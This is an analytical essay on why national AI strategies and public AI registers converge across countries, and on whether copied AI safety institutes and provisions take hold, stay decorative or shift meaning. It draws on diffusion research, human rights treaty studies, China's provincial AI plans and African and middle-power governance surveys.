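Governments that respond separately to the same event converge without diffusion, since each would have acted even if the others had not. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may have been such an event. Officials in many countries could try it within weeks, and even a government that had never read a foreign strategy had a new reason to write its own. Radu reports in *The second generation of national AI strategies* that eight governments had already updated their strategies or action plans as general-purpose AI was becoming mainstream, and describes this second generation as fast-tracked. That fits a common response to the technology, although a government with a plan from 2018 would probably have been due to revise it anyway.

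ChatGPT had less visible effect on first strategies. Of the 205 governments that Faveri and Bhasin searched, 156 had no strategy at the end of 2020, 137 had none at the end of 2022 and 110 had none at the end of 2025. From these totals one can work out the average chance that a government without a strategy adopted one in a given year:

| Period | Governments without a strategy, start to end | Average yearly chance of adopting |
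|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 205 to 156 | 6.6% |
| 2021–2022 | 156 to 137 | 6.3% |
| 2023–2025 | 137 to 110 | 7.1% |

The chance that a government without an AI strategy would adopt one barely changed after ChatGPT's release, or as the share of governments with a strategy rose from zero to nearly half. The latter counts against any theory in which each adoption makes the next much more likely. But the keenest and best-equipped governments probably adopted first, leaving those that were harder to persuade. The technology, other governments or both could therefore have pushed governments to adopt even though the rate stayed steady.

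Sovereign AI programmes fit the timing much better, since almost all of them date from after ChatGPT's release. But a shared event and diffusion can both play a part. The release may have led a minister to decide that the country needed its own model, and officials may then have looked abroad to see what such a project should include.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what they predict about which countries adopt a strategy, when they adopt it, where the text comes from and what the drafters leave out.

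| Explanation | Who adopts | When | Source of the text | What drafters leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Governments that depend on the same power or lender | After it sets a condition, often before a payment or deadline | The stronger party's laws or demands | Whatever the stronger party doesn't check |
| Copying | Governments unsure what works | After a country they admire | That country's strategy | Parts that are costly or hard to reproduce |
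| Shared templates | Members and clients of the same organisations | After a handbook, assessment or advisory project | The organisation's texts | Whatever the template omits |
| Economic rivalry | Countries seeking the same investors | Soon after a close rival | The rival's incentives | Duties that might put investors off |
| Shared event | Governments the event affects, whether or not they have links | At about the same time | No common foreign source | Different things in different countries |

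Publication dates alone seldom show why strategies converge. A government that publishes a strategy a year after its neighbour may have copied it, competed with it, hired the same consultant or taken a year longer to react to ChatGPT. Tracing where the text came from is more informative, because governments responding separately to the same event should not reproduce the same paragraphs from foreign documents.

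Omissions can also help tell the explanations apart, if they are unusual enough. When many strategies lack a duty to test advanced models, their drafters may have used a template without one, or they may have feared scaring off investors. Minutes in which officials discussed the duty and rejected it as bad for business would support rivalry as the explanation. If nobody raised the subject, the template is the better explanation.

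### The standard test

Researchers have known about the underlying problem since at least 1889, when the British scientist Francis Galton commented on a paper comparing marriage laws among different peoples. Galton pointed out that some of the peoples might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make those customs copies of one original rather than independent cases. Scholars long treated such links as a nuisance, but more recent studies of diffusion measure them.

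The usual method is to take every country that has not yet adopted a policy and estimate its chance of doing so in each year:

log-odds of adoption = baseline + country traits + ρ × share of linked countries that have adopted

The odds are the chance of adopting divided by the chance of not adopting, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Researchers use log-odds because a chance has to stay between 0 and 1, while log-odds can take any value. The country traits might include income and the number of AI researchers. The share of linked countries usually comes from the year before, so that the supposed influence precedes the decision. ρ (rho) is the strength of the link. If ρ is zero, what linked countries do makes no difference once the model has allowed for everything else.

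The researcher decides what counts as a link between countries, and each choice tests a different explanation. A researcher can test for pressure by linking countries through aid, and for rivalry by linking countries with similar exports. They might test for copying by linking countries with a similar rank in an AI index, and for the influence of templates by linking members of the same organisations. Links can also carry different weights, so that a country's largest trading partner counts for more than a minor one.

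In an invented example, a country has a 5 per cent chance of adopting a strategy this year, and a fifth of its trading partners already have one. Its odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and its log-odds are about −2.94. The share of partners with a strategy then rises from 0.2 to 0.7, while nothing else changes. If ρ is 0.8, the log-odds rise by 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, to about −2.54. That corresponds to odds of 0.079 and a chance of about 7.3 per cent. If these yearly chances stay constant, the increase raises the country's chance of adopting within five years from 23 per cent to about 31 per cent.

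*The Globalization of Liberalization* (Simmons and Elkins, 2004) ran an influential test of this general kind on governments' decisions to open or restrict their economies. It covered 182 countries, according to Gilardi. A government was more likely to change its policy when its competitors for capital had changed theirs, and also when countries with the same main religion had. Religion has no obvious bearing on exchange rates, so the second result suggests that governments also follow countries they regard as similar to themselves.

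Garrett and colleagues found strong support across their collection for competition and emulation (adopting what others regard as the right policy) as explanations, but much less for coercion or learning. One study they review found that governments cut their workforces more readily after evidence that cuts had helped other economies, but evidence that cuts had failed did not deter them. AI officials may likewise give more weight to foreign successes than to failures. These results concern earlier economic and political reforms, so they offer only a starting guess about AI.

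### How the test can mislead

A shared event can look exactly like diffusion. Suppose, with the same numbers, that links have no effect and that ChatGPT alone raised every country's yearly chance from 5 to 7.3 per cent. Over the same period, the share of trading partners with a strategy rose from 0.2 to 0.7 as governments adopted strategies independently. A researcher who compared only the two periods would calculate a ρ of 0.8 and wrongly attribute the increase to diffusion.

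The remedy is to compare countries within the same year. If countries with few adopting partners and countries with many both have a 7.3 per cent chance of adopting, the links don't matter. Researchers can build this comparison into the model by giving each year its own baseline. This fully removes the event's effect only if the event affected every country equally, and ChatGPT surely didn't. It worked better in English than in many smaller languages, and English-speaking countries also have close ties with one another. Gilardi generally recommends separate baselines for years and countries but warns that they don't solve everything.

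Linked countries may also be alike in ways that the data don't record. Two neighbours might both have an energetic digital minister, or a university system that trains many engineers. If they adopt strategies at about the same time for that reason, a researcher could wrongly conclude that one influenced the other.

Overlapping links cause a different problem. Ireland trades with Germany and belongs with it to the European Union and the OECD. When Germany adopted a strategy, the share of Ireland's trading partners with one rose, and so did the share of its fellow EU and OECD members. A researcher who included only trade would attribute the effect of all these links to trade. Including every link avoids that error but may make the estimates too uncertain to use. The most informative countries are those that trade and membership link to different countries, such as Australia, an OECD member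 whose largest trading partner, China, is outside the organization.

Even a well-measured link can have more than one explanation. Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU-style AI law to spread particularly to countries that trade heavily with the EU. If a test confirmed this, the value of ρ would be the same whether those governments feared losing market access or their companies were already following EU rules.

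No published study appears to have run this test on the adoption of national AI strategies across countries. The comparisons by Faveri and Bhasin and by Singh and colleagues measure similarity between documents, and neither examines whether a government's decision to adopt a strategy depended on what its partners had already done. The test looks feasible. Following the 205 governments from 2017 to 2025, each until it adopted a strategy, would provide roughly 1,400 yearly observations. Only 95 of those would end in adoption, which is enough to compare a few kinds of link between governments but not dozens.

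Documents can supply evidence that the statistics lack, such as where a law's text came from. Gilardi cites a study of tax blacklists, which are lists of countries that a government regards as tax havens. Venezuela's law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature and the need to respect the Mexican constitution. Mexico's list had included Venezuela, so by copying it Venezuela blacklisted itself.

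### Clustering in public AI registers

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) offers a more careful way to measure similarity. It compares public AI registers, the lists governments publish of the AI systems they use, by checking which of 23 fields each register includes. For each pair of registers, it divides the number of fields that both include by the number that at least one includes, so a score of 1 means that the two have exactly the same fields.

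If registers spread through borrowing, those launched at about the same time might be more alike. Pairs launched within two years of each other had an average similarity score of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for the rest. Das and Guha then randomly shuffled the launch years among the registers many times. About 18 per cent of the shuffles produced a gap at least that large (p = 0.184), so the difference is weak evidence of borrowing.

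Das and Guha didn't find clear regional groups either. Chile and Colombia had the most similar registers, but the next most similar pair was Mexico's register and a European collection covering many countries. They treat clustering as a clue to diffusion rather than a test of it, since registers may also look alike because there are only so many ways to describe an AI system.

That caution is right, and it also applies to their negative result. A government can copy a five-year-old register, so borrowing can produce similar registers with distant dates. Two governments reacting separately to the same scandal might publish similar registers within months of each other. The sample is also small, since the 120 pairs come from only 16 registers.

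Registers have spread much more widely than the fields that would make them useful for safety. Every register names the system and the organisation responsible for it, but only the Dutch and American ones have fields for risks, and only the French and American ones have fields for outside evaluation. The American register has the most fields, 21 of the 23, but also the lowest average completion rate, at 55 per cent.

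### How China's provinces took up a national plan

China's provinces make a good comparison because the original text and its date are known. The central government published its national AI plan in July 2017 and expected provincial governments to act on it. *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) traced the provincial plans that cited it. By May 2023, 24 of 31 provincial-level governments had such a plan. The other seven, including Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, did not, so even a central mandate in a one-party state did not produce complete adoption.

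The provinces changed the plan as they adopted it. The national text presents AI as a focus of international competition and mentions national security eight times. All the provincial plans together mention national security four times, and the Beijing and Shanghai plans don't mention it at all. Several provinces discuss defence, mainly those with large military industries that had products to sell, such as Shaanxi and Sichuan.

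Provincial governments were much keener on growth than the central government, which wanted the core AI industry to produce 150 billion yuan of output in 2020. The targets of the provinces that set one add up to about 432 billion, nearly three times as much, although Khanal and colleagues had to estimate some of them from targets for later years. Anhui's government gave rivalry as a main reason for its plan, noting that other provinces had already published theirs to gain an advantage. The provinces took their wording from the central government under pressure from above, but competition with neighbours was part of their motive. A country could similarly take the wording of its strategy from Brussels while being motivated by competition with its neighbours.

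Khanal and colleagues also suggest that some provinces adopted quickly to show loyalty and chose to "copy and paste" the central policy. Poorer provinces did adopt faster in their data, with a median of about 250 days for the poorer half of the 24 adopters and about 390 for the richer half. But speed doesn't prove copying, and their counts of key terms can't show whether whole passages match. Some of their dates also conflict. For example, they put Anhui's delay at 623 days but date its plan to July 2020, three years after the national one.

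Guangxi, a relatively poor region on the border with Vietnam, fits none of the general patterns. Its government introduced 20 AI policies, more than Beijing's did, and used every type of policy instrument in the study. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to regional leaders who were enthusiastic about technology and hoped to use AI to strengthen ties with Southeast Asia. Some national strategies probably also owe more to one determined politician than to anything happening abroad.

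### Which explanation fits which governments

The evidence for pressure is strongest for candidates for EU membership, such as Moldova, where the legal requirement came before the policy. It is weaker for existing members. Singh and colleagues found that most members' strategies share a topic with the EU's own documents, but they describe the influence as reciprocal, since member states also shape what the EU writes. The Commission's request for national strategies was closer to coordination than to coercion, because it didn't penalise members that were late.

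The first governments to adopt AI strategies had few examples to copy and no international handbook. Their own research strength and the rapid progress in deep learning (the training of large neural networks) during the 2010s are a more natural explanation than imitation or international guidance. China's plan also presents AI as a contest between nations, so rivalry probably mattered there. But rivalry need not have made the leading powers' strategies alike, because governments competing for the same goal may choose different policies. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* adds that competing economic interests only partly explain why American, Chinese and European policies differ.

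For poorer countries that adopted later, templates and copying are the most plausible explanations, but the evidence is thin. In Singh and colleagues' analysis, the World Bank shares a topic with India, Mauritius, Uganda and Egypt, but also with Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which don't need development loans, so the overlap is weak evidence of the Bank's influence. The shared words include "farmers", "startups" and "emerging markets", which many governments could have chosen for themselves.

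The texts of most United Nations bodies in the analysis share little vocabulary with national strategies. This is weaker evidence against the template explanation than it might seem, because specialised agencies write about their own subjects. In *AI's Shadow Global Governance*, J.P. Singh points out that the World Health Organization's texts should be compared with national strategies for AI in health. The analysis also leaves out the OECD, whose principles the Norwegian drafters demonstrably used.

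There is little sign that governments mainly copy culturally similar countries. Denford and colleagues checked whether such countries took similar approaches, and one of the three pairs with identical approaches was Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.

Sovereign AI programmes offer the strongest case for rivalry and the shared shock of ChatGPT as explanations of convergence. They multiplied soon after ChatGPT's release, among governments with different allies and advisers, and many involve data centres that countries compete for. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to know whether governments whose closest competitors had already launched a project were more likely to launch one than other governments in the same year. If they were not, the shared shock would be the simpler explanation.

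## The case that copied safety provisions take hold and the case that they stay decorative

A safety provision such as an AI safety institute can work well or do very little, whether a government copied it from Britain or designed its own. Research on courts, schools and human rights gives reasons to expect either outcome. It also suggests a third, in which the provision survives but the meaning of "safety" changes.

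### Why copied provisions might stay decorative

A government gets much of the credit for a safety institute when it announces it. Making the institute effective takes years and may annoy companies the government wants to attract. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has succeeded. An institute that finds no dangerous models may be incompetent, or there may have been none to find. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to decouple their formal structures from their actual practices when output is hard to evaluate, as it is here.

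*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes isomorphic mimicry, in which governments copy the look of working institutions. In the Solomon Islands, an international assistance mission built a modern courthouse and jail that cost millions of dollars, but the country lacked the people and routine payments needed to run a justice system. The courthouse was used only twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing and magistrates seldom visited.

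This can happen without anyone being cynical. An organisation can earn its standing through results or by resembling something that experts admire, and Pritchett and colleagues argue that development agencies often reward resemblance. An agency can report at the end of the year that it held training sessions and helped to pass a law. Improving the courts takes much longer, and it is harder to show who deserves the credit.

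Mozambique's reform of its public finances is a less extreme case. By the donors' criteria, the country did better than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius. Its average grade was B for laws and procedures on paper and C for how officials applied them. Officials complained that nobody had asked them what sort of system they needed. Still, they put some of the reform into practice, and money moved more efficiently through the new information system.

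Copied institutions can also fail because governments ask too much of them too early, which Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing. A new institute with four evaluators might manage to test one model properly. If its minister asks it to certify every advanced model on the market, it will probably issue certificates without doing much testing, and its staff will learn little.

These are mostly gaps between policy and practice, called policy–practice decoupling. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) drew attention to means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation does what it promised but its actions have little to do with the goal. For example, an institute might run every test in its manual even though the tests can't detect the abilities that make a model dangerous.

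Bromley and Powell argue that pressure for accountability pushes organisations to carry out their policies, so the more common and more serious problem has become means–ends decoupling, where nobody knows whether the work achieves its purpose. An organisation in this position adds more internal structure, keeps reforming itself and often diverts resources from its main goals. A small safety institute, for example, could spend much of its time reporting how many tests it had run.

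India's schools show that a government can spend substantial sums on education without reducing teacher absence. In 1996 researchers found that 48 per cent of teachers were absent in the rural areas they surveyed. In 2001 the government launched a national programme that increased school budgets and hired and trained teachers. Enrolment rose and many buildings improved, but when the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48 per cent.

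Pritchett and colleagues accept some kinds of copying. A good vaccine works in most countries, so nobody needs to invent it again. They are much more doubtful about copying institutions that depend on officials using their judgement in many individual cases. AI evaluation has elements of both. A foreign institute can share its test software, and a model that gives bomb-making instructions in one country will probably give them in another. But the software doesn't give local officials the authority to stop a purchase, or the confidence to use that authority.

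### Why they might take hold

Meyer and Rowan accepted that even an institute that exists mainly for show can win the commitment of its staff. The staff also have a reason to defend it when a finance ministry looks for savings. But they might protect its budget at the expense of its purpose, by avoiding any finding that would upset the minister.

Testing models also builds skill. Evaluators who have tested ten models know which tests break and which results to distrust, and they can train new recruits. The Indian case suggests that spending doesn't guarantee skill, but an institute that does even a modest amount of real testing may be able to do more later.

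Public promises can matter even when the government that made them was insincere, because they give critics a standard to hold it to. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the communist governments of eastern Europe endorsed human rights they had little intention of respecting. Activists then used the text against them. Similarly, a government that promises to test advanced models before using them, and then doesn't, may have to explain why to a journalist.

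If a copied safety body does take hold, reported problems may rise at first. Francisco Ramirez, who studied national human rights institutions with Wade Cole using data from 1981 to 2004, compares them in a Stanford Graduate School of Education article to a new sexual harassment policy. Reports may rise after such a policy because people feel able to make them, then fall as behaviour changes. A rise in reported AI incidents after a country opened a safety institute would therefore be poor evidence that the institute had failed.

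### What happened after governments ratified human rights treaties

Human rights treaties offer a large test of both arguments because many governments adopted them and enforcement is weak. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) examined 153 states from 1976 to 1999. For each state, they counted how many of six main UN treaties it had ratified, including those on torture, civil and political rights, and the rights of the child, and how many international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) its citizens belonged to.

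They measured repression using annual reports, mainly from the US State Department and secondarily from Amnesty International. Each state received a yearly score from 5, where political imprisonment and torture were rare, to 1, where terror affected the whole population. They estimated how treaties and NGO memberships were related to the score, allowing for income, trade, democracy, population and the state's past record.

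States that had ratified more human rights treaties had somewhat worse scores than otherwise similar states. This held for the total and for each treaty separately, though the evidence for the treaty on racial discrimination was weak. Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, and its violations reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995. States whose citizens belonged to more international NGOs had better scores. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the "paradox of empty promises": ratifying requires little of a government and may even shield it from criticism, but the treaties help make human rights a standard that campaigners can use.

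The finding that treaties are associated with worse behaviour is less certain than the finding that they don't help by themselves. In the main model, each additional treaty was associated with a drop of 0.069 in a state's position on the underlying scale. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui gave each year its own baseline, the figure fell to 0.034, with a standard error of 0.024, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. That model also left out past repression, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. The association with NGO memberships remained.

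Monitoring may explain why the year matters so much. Suppose a government commits 100 abuses in 1980 and monitors record 30 of them. By 1999 it commits 60, but monitors look harder and record 45. Recorded abuse has risen by half while actual abuse has fallen by 40 per cent. Since governments also ratified more treaties over this period, a researcher could easily conclude that treaties had increased abuse.

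*The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss 2017) used data that allow for this change in monitoring and found that ratification was associated with *greater* respect for human rights. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had checked a random sample of 15 states and found no systematic increase in how much State Department reports said about torture after a state ratified the torture treaty. But they compared reports only three years either side of ratification, so their check wouldn't have detected monitors gradually classing more acts as torture.

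Fariss's result makes it hard to use the treaties as proof that formal promises are empty, but it doesn't prove that they work. The Journalist's Resource notes in its summary that governments that already respected human rights may have been more likely to ratify, the treaties may have improved governments' behaviour, or both. The NGO result has a similar weakness, because a government that represses its citizens less is also more likely to let them join international organisations.

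Human rights treaties are only loosely comparable to AI safety provisions. A human rights treaty requires a government to restrain its own police, while a safety institute mostly examines products that companies make, often abroad, so a government may resist it less. But a dangerous ability in an AI model is much harder for outsiders to document than torture, because campaigners can meet a torture victim or find a prison.

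### When safety comes to mean something else

A copied provision can also take hold but do a different job from the original. It has a secure budget and busy staff, but the staff have redefined the problem. Translation and the broad meaning of the English word "safety" both make the problem easy to redefine.

Cybersecurity is the nearest substitute for AI safety. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) defines AI safety as preventing unintended harm from AI systems, and AI security more narrowly as protecting models, data and infrastructure from malicious interference, though it notes that security can also include using AI for cyber-defence. A government with a cybersecurity agency could make it responsible for AI safety and keep doing much what it did before. The agency might protect a model well from thieves without checking what the model could help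 its legitimate users do.

Governments can also use safety provisions to control what people say. A government may sincerely want to stop deepfakes during an election, then use the same powers against its critics. Segun and colleagues cite a report that Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems in 2022 to delete posts it considered inappropriate or hostile to the government. No AI safety institute was involved, but the example shows why it matters which officials define "harmful content".

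Other changes look more like improvements. The African Union's strategy sorts AI risks into environmental, system-level and structural risks, and risks to African values. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that the environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres' demand for water, and that the structural risks include unemployment. The drafters have good reason to start with environmental risks, given Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil. But a government could work hard on all of these risks without ever testing a model.

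Segun and colleagues also propose an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. This changes the usual emphasis of safety testing but keeps its method, since someone still has to look for failures in a model. The tests may also reveal failures that foreign institutes miss. To tell an adaptation from a dilution, it seems most useful to ask whether, under the new meaning, anyone still has to look for harm that the AI system could cause and report any they find.

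### Whether the imported model addresses the wrong harms

Some critics would object even if poorer countries copied safety institutes perfectly. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue that these institutes watch for the future dangers of the most advanced models, while much simpler systems already make decisions about poor people. Many poorer countries lack the other kinds of scrutiny that rich countries have for such systems, so an institute that ignores these systems leaves a larger gap there.

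Galdon Clavell and Magaard's best example is a system in an unnamed Latin American country that scores the risks facing 3.9 million children, using 280 pieces of data. An audit found that in practice it worked as a poverty detector, and that it often scored children unlike those in its training data. An institute that tested only frontier models would never have looked at it. Latin American governments have at least 234 known public-sector algorithms, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty audits and assessments of deployed systems published in a decade across Latin America, the Caribbean, Africa, and South and Southeast Asia.

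They write for Eticas, which carries out such audits, so they have an interest in more demand for them. Much of their evidence comes from Eticas's own work. But others can easily check how few audits have been published, and the authors' interest doesn't make the child-welfare system less worrying.

But frontier models are also used in countries that don't build them. Segun and colleagues argue that the risks are universal, although their effects will be uneven. They cite a self-described youth organisation that used ChatGPT to write comments on its own social media posts around Ghana's presidential election. OpenAI discovered this and banned the accounts. The case shows that a country can't avoid the problems of advanced models by not building any, but it doesn't show that Ghana needed an institute of its own, because the misuse was fairly mild and OpenAI caught it.

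The two sides are also describing increasingly similar systems. If a welfare ministry builds its chatbot on a general-purpose model, it needs to know the model's general failures and how the chatbot treats claimants. One small team could test both, though perhaps neither very thoroughly. Galdon Clavell and Magaard reply that skilled evaluators will appear if someone pays for evaluations, and they want development funders to require evaluations. If they are right, the shortage of specialists is a weaker reason to choose one kind of testing over the other.

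### Five tests of substance

The five tests of substance make these arguments easier to settle. Suppose a middle-income country announces an AI safety institute, and a researcher visits two years later.

| Test | What would count as evidence | What the researcher finds |
|---|---|---|
| Named | A published text that announces it | The national AI strategy gives it a paragraph |
| Mandated | A law or decree that assigns the task and the powers to do it | A decree tells it to evaluate AI systems that ministries plan to buy, but it can't demand access to the underlying models |
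| Resourced | Money spent and posts filled | The government promised €3 million a year and spent €1.2 million; 6 of 15 posts are filled |
| Used | Officials who request and read its reports | Ministries sent it 20 systems, and it reported on all of them |
| Able to change a decision | A purchase or launch that someone stopped, delayed or altered because of a report | All 20 purchases went ahead unchanged |

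The institute clearly passes the first test and partly passes the next two. Ministries use it, if they read the reports. The last row may not prove that the institute is decorative. Suppose 5 per cent of systems have a fault serious enough to stop a purchase, and its evaluations catch 60 per cent of those. Each evaluation then has a 3 per cent chance of finding one, and the chance that 20 in a row find none is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent. After 100 evaluations, that chance would fall to about 5 per cent.

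So the researcher should look at what happens after a bad result. Suppose the twenty-first system is a chatbot for benefit claims, and the institute finds that it gives wrong advice in a minority language. The institute fails the fifth test if the ministry launches the chatbot anyway, and passes if the supplier has to fix it first, even if nobody cancels the contract. The researcher would still need to check the dates, in case the ministry had already found the fault itself.

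Some evaluations have led to action and others have not. The audit of the Latin American child-welfare system was completed in March 2020 but has never been published. In Buenos Aires, court-ordered technical examinations found that a facial recognition system meant for fugitives had run searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list, and the system was ruled unconstitutional. Campaigners had brought that case, and the examiners' findings had a judge's backing, which matters more to the fifth test than whether the examiners belonged to an institute.

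Passing all five tests wouldn't prove that a country was safer. A flawed product evaluation can stop a good product, and an institute can influence many purchases while missing the fault that does the most damage. The five tests are much better at detecting policy–practice decoupling than means–ends decoupling. To detect means–ends decoupling, a researcher would have to compare the institute's reports with what later went wrong.

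### Where the positions part

The positions differ first in what they imply governments will write. If safety provisions are decorative, strategies should repeat the leading countries' phrases without naming an agency or a deadline. If provisions take hold, later versions should become more specific as officials learn what they need. If the meaning of "safety" changes, the word will remain in the text but the list of harms it covers will change.

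The two cases also imply different behavior from institutes. A decorative institute may hold workshops and sign agreements, but it will seldom publish a result that embarrasses anyone. One that has taken hold will probably test models and have some influence on what officials do next. One whose purpose has changed may be just as active, so researchers have to read its reports, rather than count them, to tell the difference.

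Law is a harder test, because a binding duty can cost companies money and make a government unpopular with them. Those who think the provisions stay decorative would expect promises to remain voluntary, or to become legal duties with no one to enforce them. Those who think the provisions take hold would expect voluntary testing to build the skills and support that make a legal duty possible. A country could also pass a demanding law about cybersecurity or online speech and call it AI safety.

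The last disagreement is about what happens when a provision loses its sponsor. A minister may leave, a foreign funder may stop paying, or the country that set the example may lose interest. A provision with its own defenders should survive this better than one that existed to please the sponsor. But survival alone doesn't show that the provision has taken hold, because a harmless office with a small budget can last for decades if nobody gains much by closing it. Better evidence would be an institute that kept its evaluators and its powers, and went on publishing unwelcome results, after the people who had wanted it were gone.

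## Risk language in strategies and safety conditions in sovereign AI programmes

A government can add a paragraph about risk to its AI strategy with little effort or expense. It has more power when it funds a national model, because it can withhold the next instalment until the developer has tested the model for safety. The text of a strategy can show that a government has named a safety provision, which is the first test of substance, while the funding terms can show whether it has also given that provision a mandate and resources.

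### What African governments write

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, compared how African governments describe AI's benefits and dangers. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten states and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the Union. They rated each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and the detail of its implementation plans.

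All 13 countries and the African Union got a high rating for emphasis on development. Their attention to safety varied much more:

| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Nine countries have ratings for both their strategies and their public statements. Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia scored lower on safety in their statements, South Africa scored higher, and the other four scored the same. Ethiopia had the largest drop, from medium-high in its strategy to low in its statements. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." The specialists who draft strategies may worry more about risk than the politicians who present them. The lower scores may also reflect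 the setting, since a minister opening a data centre will naturally talk about growth, and Iluobe and Selvan warn that the statements depend on occasion and audience.

Most of the dangers that governments mentioned were near-term, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, privacy breaches and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" and found very little about "structural" dangers, which include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, dependence on foreign technology, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. The distinction isn't sharp, though. Iluobe and Selvan report that Kenya's government raised data colonialism and the power of platforms, which sound much like dependence and concentrated power. They may therefore understate how much African governments write about structural risk, but their finding looks solid for the dangers of highly capable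 AI systems.

The ratings also depend on judgement. Iluobe and Selvan describe what each rating covers but don't define the boundary between medium and high. They rate the implementation plans of 12 of the 13 countries as substantive, although Onunwa and Shehu found that few African governments had attached budgets or laws to their strategies.

One defence of these governments is that AI safety is a luxury that a country short of electricity and doctors can reasonably postpone. Iluobe and Selvan partly agree, but reply that disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already doing harm, and that early choices about infrastructure and suppliers are hard to reverse. The first point is a good reason to act on near-term harms, but African governments already write about those. Only the second is relevant to the longer-term dangers these governments leave out.

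Action on safety seems to lag behind the written strategies. Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8 per cent of the African states in their data showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability, whereas seven of the 13 strategies above received at least a medium safety rating. The samples differ, so the size of the gap means little.

### Which dangers governments name

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI. It defines "middle powers" as influential jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, and its 20 include Britain, Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and the European Union. The study codes individual provisions rather than whole documents, and records which dangers each provision on risk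 assessment covers, which can be more than one.

| Danger | Risk-assessment provisions |
|---|---|
| Cross-cutting risks | 29 |
| Fundamental rights | 21 |
| Cybersecurity | 21 |
| Harm to democracy, or manipulation of society | 15 |
| Loss of control over AI systems | 11 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 11 |
| Concentration of power | 5 |

These figures probably overstate how much attention governments pay to loss of control and weapons. Schwab and colleagues normally excluded documents about AI in general but included those with a provision on either danger. They made no such exception for fundamental rights. However, they also excluded defence and national security, where governments may well have done much of their work on weapons.

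Few of the provisions on catastrophic dangers apply before a developer releases a model. Those that do include five on loss of control, all in European Union instruments, and six on weapons, five of them European and one from a voluntary testing framework in Singapore. Most of the other provisions only commit a public authority to monitor the risk. Outright bans are even rarer. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, one concerns these weapons and none concerns offensive hacking.

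Governments that write about loss of control describe it very differently. The Emirati government's ethics principles rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and a working kill switch. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models commits developers not to proceed in some circumstances. Schwab and colleagues point out that no two of these share a threshold. A study that only recorded whether a document mentioned loss of control would score all four the same.

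In a larger study, researchers at the MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies AI risks, used a language model to rate about 1,000 governance documents from a collection maintained by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The most widely covered risks were attacks on AI systems, failures of governance, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Environmental harm and the centralisation of power were among the least covered.

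Most of these documents come from the American federal government, and many are only proposals, so they are weak evidence of what other countries have copied. The researchers also found that the language model tended to count a document as covering a risk just because it used governance language, which could easily have pushed "governance failure" up the list. The expanded version announced in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) also records each document's legislative status, which should make it easier to separate proposals from enacted law.

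Still, concentration of power ranks near the bottom in all three studies, despite their different methods and countries. The most likely reason is that most governments already have a privacy regulator and a cybersecurity agency, which know how to write about their own subjects, but few have an office responsible for preventing a handful of AI companies from becoming too powerful.

### What "safety" refers to

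Two governments can both promise safe AI and mean different things by it. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for such differences by measuring which words appear near "safety" in American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each text and calculated a score for every pair of words:

score = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

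Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 if the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other. Suppose "safety" is in 10 per cent of windows, "health" is in 5 per cent, and both are in 2 per cent. By chance, both would be in 0.5 per cent, so they appear together four times as often as that, and the score is ln 4 / −ln 0.02, or about 0.35.

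The word closest to "safety" was "health" in the European texts (score 0.52), "robustness" in the American texts (0.38) and "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name. On their reading, the EU certifies a product, the United States improves a technical system, and China protects social order.

That conclusion goes further than the scores support. Words can be neighbours because drafters put them in the same list, and the EU's AI Act repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". American guidance also treats robustness and safety as separate properties, according to Schwab and colleagues, even though the words often appear together. In the Chinese texts, the word for evaluation or testing scored 0.23, almost as high as stability. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means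 security, so it would have different neighbours even if the two governments had identical policies.

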